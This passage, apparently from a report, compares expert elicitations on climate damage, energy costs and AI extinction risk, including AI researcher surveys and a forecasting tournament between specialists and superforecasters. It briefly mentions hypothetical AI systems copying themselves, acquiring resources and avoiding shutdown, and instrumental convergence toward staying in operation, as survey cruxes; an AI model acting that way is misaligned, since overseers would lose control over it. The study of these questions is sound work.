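Only about 9% of the people Pindyck contacted gave usable answers. He warns that people with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and that some may have exaggerated the probabilities to influence policy. His comparison of fields uses a much larger sample than Nordhaus's, but the sample is not representative of either profession.

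### Costs of nuclear and solar power

Researchers have also compared experts' estimates of what energy technologies will cost. A technology's cost is easier to define than climate damage, and several teams had asked different experts similar questions, so researchers could separate the effect of the expert from that of the questionnaire. These studies compare experts by employer, not by academic discipline.

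Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined three elicitations from the United States and Europe about the cost of nuclear power in 2030. After controlling for the design of each elicitation and the type of reactor, they found that industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher. The difference between industry and academia was smaller than a typical expert's own uncertainty, since the distance between an expert's low and high estimates averaged 58% of that expert's central estimate.

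The same research group found no such difference for solar power. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2015) combined five studies with 65 experts in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions on experts' estimates of the future costs of photovoltaics*. Neither employer nor nationality affected the central estimates, but experts who answered in person expected lower costs than those who answered online.

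*Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, 2017) examined 16 elicitations with 169 experts on five technologies. Academics and public-sector experts generally gave wider ranges for their estimates than experts from private companies, although the effect varied by technology. Experts also gave wider ranges in person than online or by post. A panel of company engineers might therefore look more certain than a panel of academics even if both had the same central estimate.

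### Why Nordhaus's experts disagreed

The gaps between employers in the energy studies were at most about a third, while the gap between fields in Nordhaus's survey was ninefold. One likely reason is that his experts were not all estimating the same thing. Howard and Sylvan describe his question as covering only market effects, while Roughgarden and Schneider say it implicitly included non-market losses, such as the loss of species. The participants could have read the question differently too.

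There is some direct evidence that Nordhaus's respondents counted different things as damage. He asked them how much of the damage would appear in the standard national accounts. Leaving aside the two highest and two lowest estimates, Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected more damage tended to place a larger share of it outside those accounts. Pindyck told his respondents to include indirect effects such as ecosystem destruction, social unrest and deaths, and his two groups' estimates were much closer together than those of Nordhaus's groups. That could be because they were counting the same things, but his survey also had different participants and came more than twenty years later.

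Experts' values affected which losses they counted. One economist told Nordhaus that the existence of species was irrelevant to his answer: "I don't care about ants except for drugs." He estimated the loss from 3°C of warming at 1.5%. An ecologist who agreed with him about every physical and economic effect but considered extinction a loss in itself would have given a higher number.

The participants also disagreed about facts, especially about how well societies can adapt. One economist thought that energy and brain power were the only long-run limits to growth, so with enough of both, people could prevent any significant cost. Another participant feared a response like that of the Dark Ages. Nordhaus reported that one participant suggested economists know little about ecosystems and natural scientists know equally little about how well societies adapt. If so, neither group's average should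 replace the other's in a model, because each group was guessing about the part of the problem that the other had studied.

Keen and colleagues think the economists were wrong. They object that Nordhaus's 1991 estimate treated 87% of the American economy as almost unaffected by climate change, largely because the work is done indoors. They also object that economists' models mostly leave out abrupt changes such as the loss of ice sheets. The first objection is strong, since floods and fires damage factories too. But it applies to published estimates, and the participants in the 1994 survey did not have to use Nordhaus's method. The later surveys partly support the natural scientists, because economists who specialise in climate now expect losses several times as large as most participants in the 1994 survey did.

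Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) found in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* that experts can also agree about policy without sharing a view of the problem. The reverse is also possible. The experts Nordhaus interviewed disagreed about facts, values and the definition of damage. Because one side of the comparison had only two natural scientists, the interviews cannot show how much each source of disagreement contributed, or how large the gap would have been between the two professions as a whole.

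## Surveys of AI researchers and other AI specialists

Nordhaus and Pindyck compared whole professions, but most AI specialists are computer scientists, so surveys of them mainly show whether smaller communities in and around computer science give different estimates. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) put the same questions to four such communities. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the second had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted these conferences. The third group was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

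Participants first estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Then, assuming it would exist, they divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst outcome was labeled "existential catastrophe".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
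|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | About 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

The groups roughly agreed about when such machines would arrive but disagreed about the consequences. On average, conference participants put the chance of catastrophe at about 22%, compared with 7% for respondents from the Greek association and the most cited authors.

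Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The labels fit badly, because Müller and Bostrom also report that the vast majority of people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. Those people stood out for believing that AI research should aim at general intelligence, and they also expected more from it. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of matching them was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. Expectations about the technology may therefore explain the gap better than training does.

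The average for everyone who replied was 18%, but 65% of the general intelligence group replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, and those who did not reply shared the views of those in their group who did, the average would have been about 12%.

Some people declined to answer because they rejected the survey's premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies. These suggested that non-respondents did not expect machine intelligence later than respondents did, but three replies are a very small sample, and the check covered only when people expected machine intelligence, not how dangerous they thought it would be.

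### Three ways to ask about extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The survey drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, at random. All three asked for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, but they described the cause or the period differently:

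| Event | People | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. It should not have been higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

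The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change in responses. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, and the middle response fell close to the boundary between those who said 5% and those who said 10%. An extra four people in every hundred on the higher side of that boundary was enough to move the median.

The choice between mean and median matters more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that the mean answer to the first question was 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean to more than three times the median.

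### Workplace, region and prior thought

Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and in academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. In the surveys of toxicologists, by contrast, those who worked for industry saw less danger.

The median answer was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Since a small shift in answers can double this median, neither gap is strong evidence of two separate camps. Another question asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among its possible outcomes. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region.

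One of the paper's comparisons is hard to trust. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the issue gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. But in another breakdown of the same question, the median answer among those who had thought more was 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. Either one result is wrong or the two describe different people.

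Seniority had little effect on the answers. About 58% of all participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field.

These comparisons do not establish whether AI subfields differ in their views on risk. Grace and colleagues asked participants which area of AI they had worked in longest, but used the answers to project how soon each area would reach human-level performance. They also compared people who had published at the two conferences covered by their 2022 survey with those who had published only at the other venues. The two groups' expected dates for high-level machine intelligence differed by about three months, but these dates are not a direct measure of views on risk.

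The closest evidence on a single subfield is a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite. Of 327 participants, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Agreeing that an event is plausible does not assign it a probability, so the result does not show whether computational linguists are more or less worried than other AI researchers. Evidence on computer scientists and economists comes from a separate panel, which researchers have surveyed repeatedly since 2025.

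### People who work on AI safety

The widest gap is between AI researchers in general and people who work on the risk itself. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The lowest estimate was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

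The summit's question differed in covering every cause, including nuclear war, and was asked more than two years later, after AI had advanced a great deal. Some participants also distinguished between the two outcomes. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought would not necessarily make the future bad.

Self-selection probably explains much of the rest of the gap. Even so, the summit's participants disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the highest was 95%.

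Familiarity with the arguments about AI risk may also matter. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that their views fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, and those in the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation.

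Field found that the least familiar experts were also the least concerned, but this does not show whether the unfamiliarity or the lack of concern came first. Kestin and Soares surveyed the same people before and after a talk and found some evidence that learning the arguments can raise concern. In March 2026 Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction, spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Attendees answered almost the same extinction question as the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, but were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

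Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the topic raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. So hearing the case can raise newcomers' estimates, at least for an evening and when they might feel pressure to agree with the speaker.

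Familiarity with the topic did not predict the audience's estimates before the talk, and their median was already about ten times that of the AI researchers. Kestin and Soares name self-selection as a likely reason, since these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The added instruction and the later date may also have contributed.

### What worries AI researchers most

In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published papers on AI. They analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The sample was broader than that of Grace and colleagues, since it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The survey avoided probabilities and included one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

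Of the 3,718 answers, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that this share was consistent between academia and industry, which fits the 2023 survey, where the two groups also did not differ.

Karanam, who did most of the coding, also points out that some neighbouring categories concern related fears. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, accounted for 4.0% of answers. Advanced AI accounted for 2.0%, unspecified safety fears for 1.6% and disempowerment for 1.0%. Some answers fell into more than one category, so all five together cover at most 12%.

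O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" and worry about how people will use it. This finding is good evidence of what comes to mind first, but it does not contradict the 5% median, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh, by the share who chose "extreme". Researchers from the same sample gave extinction a median probability of 5%. A panel organiser who asked only for the biggest worry would therefore get a very different picture of this community from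 one who asked only for a probability.

### Objections to the 2023 survey

O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace and colleagues treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Grace and colleagues partly agree, saying that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They also report large framing effects. When they asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, the answer was 17 years away. When they named future years and asked for the probability that it would exist by then, the 50% point was 34 years away. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

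Other objections appear in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some required participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. His objection to this assumption is fair for the question about the outcomes of such machines. But the first extinction question in the table above did not include it, and the median answer was also 5%, so the assumption cannot have produced that figure.

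Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Specifying a mechanism can have drawbacks too, as the higher median for loss of control suggests. Grace replied to the critics that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Critics also complained that AI Impacts had taken money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answered that she had written a detailed case against the extinction argument.

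Question wording distorts comparisons between groups less than the estimates themselves. If the wording inflated everyone's estimate by a similar factor, the true median might be 1% instead of 5%, but researchers in industry and academia would still agree with each other. The comparison would be misleading only if the wording affected one group more than another.

Non-response is a separate problem, but correcting for it would hardly change the result, because the groups that replied less often gave much the same answers as the others. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. As Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, had suspected, senior people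 were underrepresented.

Those checks cannot show whether the people who replied were more worried about the subject than people with the same jobs and citation counts who did not. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by paying participants $50 and describing the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, although the emails also linked to their earlier surveys. Only 10% of participants said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that committed campaigners did not dominate. The London survey offered no payment and had a response rate of 7.6%, so this bias is at least as much of a concern there.

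Mitchell also objects that AI Impacts did not recruit from the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness, whose participants she also regards as leading AI researchers. Opinions were similar across the six venues it chose, but an organiser would have to invite people from the missing conferences to learn what they think.

### Catastrophe within five years, and slowing down

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's, as in the IDEA protocol. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. For 18 of the risks, they estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons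 development. With practical safeguards in place, the estimates for five risks were still above 10%.

These figures are far above the 5% for extinction, even though they cover only five years, because the event is much less extreme. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. Two experts could therefore give the same number while one imagined a pandemic and the other a financial crash. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line.

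The headline averages combine the whole panel, so they do not show whether members from different backgrounds disagreed. Delphi rounds can also narrow such disagreements. This helps if members had misunderstood a definition, but anyone who sees only the final averages cannot tell how much members disagreed at first.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It does not call for a slowdown. Because it is a petition rather than a survey, it shows that some employees are concerned but not what share of them are.

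*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions, one about policy and the other about optimism, and they may have reached different kinds of researcher. Support for a slowdown also does not show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, just as the radiation scientists' preferred standards did not show which model they believed.

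## AI specialists and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions, with the same definitions, and then discussed their answers for months. Unlike surveys of AI researchers, which compare specialists with one another, the tournament could measure how far specialists differ from careful outsiders and whether the two groups differ less after hearing each other's arguments.

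### Where superforecasters come from

IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and the organisers scored them once the outcome was clear. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led a team that called roughly the best 2% of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". They kept outperforming the others in later years, which is hard to explain by luck. Longterm Wiki says that identifying superforecasters beats a plain average of the crowd's forecasts, as do training, teamwork and weighted averaging.

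Superforecasters earn the title through their forecasting record, whatever their field. But most evidence about forecasting skill concerns geopolitical events up to two years ahead, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In one comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Nobody yet knows whether this skill carries over to questions about the year 2100.

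### From individual forecasts to team discussion

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organisers recruited experts by contacting university departments, company laboratories and groups that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They chose the 80 from several hundred applicants based on publications and work history: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate, and 15 "general" experts who study long-run threats to humanity. Some were well-published researchers and others were graduate students or think-tank staff.

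The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they compared answers, commented on each other's reasoning and revised their own forecasts. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. They offered prizes for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a financial motive to persuade others as well as to forecast accurately.

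The questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. These definitions ruled out one explanation for field effects, that a nuclear specialist and an AI specialist had different death tolls in mind when they answered.

### Scoring forecasts about 2100

Organisers can score forecasts about 2024 when the year ends, but they would have to wait most of a century to score forecasts about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a personal forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and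 those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest.

Suppose a participant believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, but expects superforecasters to say 2% and AI specialists to say 12%. She enters all three numbers, and her score depends on the last two. If everyone expects the others to reason carefully towards the truth, careful reasoning should also be the best way to predict their answers. But a good score shows only that someone understood the other participants. If most of them share a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting it.

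The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of AI catastrophe and extinction than their groups as a whole. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of AI specialists had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the specialists. Their median for extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the specialists. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for all superforecasters.

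The top fifth of AI specialists was only five people, too few to conclude that the lower numbers are more accurate. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know each other's opinions because they are a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

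### The gap on AI and the gap on nuclear war

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in the AI rows are the AI specialists, and those in the nuclear row are the nuclear specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
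| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, in percentage points, specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, however, the ratios between their estimates were similar. AI specialists put extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and nuclear specialists put extinction from nuclear war about seven times as high. The nuclear figure comes from at most a dozen specialists, so the similarity may be partly luck.

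The gap in percentage points matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on each hazard. The ratio between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates is more useful for asking whether AI specialists know something alarming about AI that outsiders miss. If they did, we would expect the ratio for AI to stand out from those for other hazards, but for extinction it does not. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the gap reflects a general difference between people who study existential risk and people who make forecasts.

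Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

Hadshar compares AI specialists only with superforecasters and gives no separate estimates of AI risk for the biologists, climate experts or nuclear experts. Those 33 people would make a useful third group because they are experts on hazards other than AI. If their estimates matched the AI specialists', knowledge of AI could hardly explain the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters.

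The size of the gap also depends on the date in the question:

| AI risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI specialists' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Both groups expected the risk to grow, but the specialists expected it much sooner.

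After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about 22 AI specialists answered conditional questions about extinction. Without any condition, these superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and the specialists put it at 2%. The organisers then told them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or had transformed the economy as much as that would. With this assumption, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 1% and the specialists' to 6%. When the organisers also moved the deadline to 2200, the estimates were 3% and 7%. Together, the shared assumption and later deadline reduced the specialists' estimate from about nine times the superforecasters' to little more than twice. The comparison is slightly rough because the conditional questions asked about extinction from any cause, not only from AI.

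A panel of the median AI specialist and the median superforecaster would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.1% if it averaged their probabilities and 5.2% if it averaged log odds. Individual estimates varied widely, however. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of all participants' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about 0.0001% to about 37%, more than five orders of magnitude.

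Even so, the two groups had similar priorities. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only after the tournament, when they were asked to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar thinks they favored AI in the earlier questions because they regarded it as underfunded at the time.

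### Four months of discussion

The institute found that the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, even among the most active participants. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side materially moved the other despite the incentives to share good arguments.

They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. They support this with two findings: strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The second finding is better evidence because the organisers could check what other people believed. The first is also consistent with honest reasoning, since someone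 can expect a few quiet years followed by a dangerous decade. Superforecasters' predictions about 2100 couldn't be checked soon either, so the same bias could have affected them.

Participants gave more ordinary reasons. Some found written comments on a website inadequate for such complicated subjects. One got feedback only after a week or more, by which time they had forgotten the arguments, and never felt connected to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had been "unprepared to explain" why he thought people underrated AI, because he had half forgotten that intelligent people disagreed. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

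Some readers doubted the experts instead. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who build robot arms. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, longer and better-organised discussions with better-informed people should bring the two sides closer to agreement.

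### A second attempt with 22 people

The institute tested this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Several also had strong forecasting records.

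The organisers chose both groups for their opinions, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how AI specialists and superforecasters differ in general. The study is useful for finding out why thoughtful people on the two sides still disagree.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the question and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

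| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six cited how governments and the public reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typo.

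Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and these lists closely matched the ones the groups had written for themselves. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved problem and that competition made companies careless. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought extinction would need many unlikely steps and that killing everyone would be very hard. But people can repeat an argument without fully appreciating it, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that deeper understanding might take longer.

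### Questions that would change their minds

Participants also searched for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would shift their estimates. They and the organisers proposed about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned 33 of the best into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened.

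A good crux must be uncertain as well as relevant. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, uncertainty is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at 50% and zero when someone is sure. Take a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. In natural logarithms, her uncertainty is 0.562 now and would average 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533 after the answer. The question would therefore remove about 5% of her uncertainty.

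The most informative question for each person removed a median of 5.3% of their uncertainty in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether ARC Evals, an evaluation organisation now called METR, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates of catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

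Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates that person expects to hold later. Someone who says 0.1% would therefore be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, so low estimates leave little room for expected change. Rosenberg and colleagues also measured each question separately and did not ask about several surprising events together, which might have a larger effect.

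The two sides disagreed about which evidence would matter. A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accepted would have cut the concerned participants' median estimate from about 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. Sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in real cases of AI systems seeking power. Neither group's median member expected to learn anything from 4% annual economic growth in the United States or from a law requiring tests of AI systems before release.

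For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to at least 5%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. A change among superforecasters would have moved the concerned group somewhat, but a change among alignment researchers would not have moved the median sceptic. This makes it harder for a panel to settle such a disagreement through discussion, because each side is mostly waiting for its own authorities to change their minds.

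### Agreement over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more agreement when they asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or leaving people with very low well-being. The median concerned participant put the probability at 40%, and the median sceptic at 30%.

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

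This fits the pattern in the tournament, where the ratio between the groups' estimates shrank as the deadline moved from 2030 to 2100. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is about how soon the danger would arrive. A panel that reports only a probability for 2100 would miss this. The remaining gap is still large. The median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%.

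### Did worried people become the experts?

The expert sample leaned towards people already concerned with existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

A comparison with ordinary AI researchers suggests that this recruitment bias did not create the gap. The tournament's AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction, against 5% in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The survey question was broader and came a year later, but nothing indicates that the tournament specialists were more worried than their profession as a whole. The concerned group of 2023, with a median of 25%, was more worried because the organisers intended it to be.

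Selection could still have shaped the group of experts earlier, when people chose to study AI, or at the end, when half of the experts left. One reader of the results proposed that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and suggested giving all participants personality tests, which nobody has reported doing.

### Did the experts copy earlier estimates?

Before forecasting, participants could read a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Their own forecasts may have stayed close to that number, as Morgan's interviewers would expect.

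The format of a question can also affect the answers. In an experiment the institute ran with college graduates, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when people answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the experts, who already had opinions, and on superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller for one group than for another would leave the risk estimates in doubt.

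Anchoring on the list of earlier estimates is a poor explanation for the gap, because superforecasters read the same list and ended up at 0.38%. Experts would have to be much more suggestible, which nobody has tested. The list may even have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many people had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimate of 10% as the extreme position and did not want to exceed it. Researchers could ask new samples of both groups for odds, without showing them earlier figures, to see whether the eightfold gap remains.

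### Base rates

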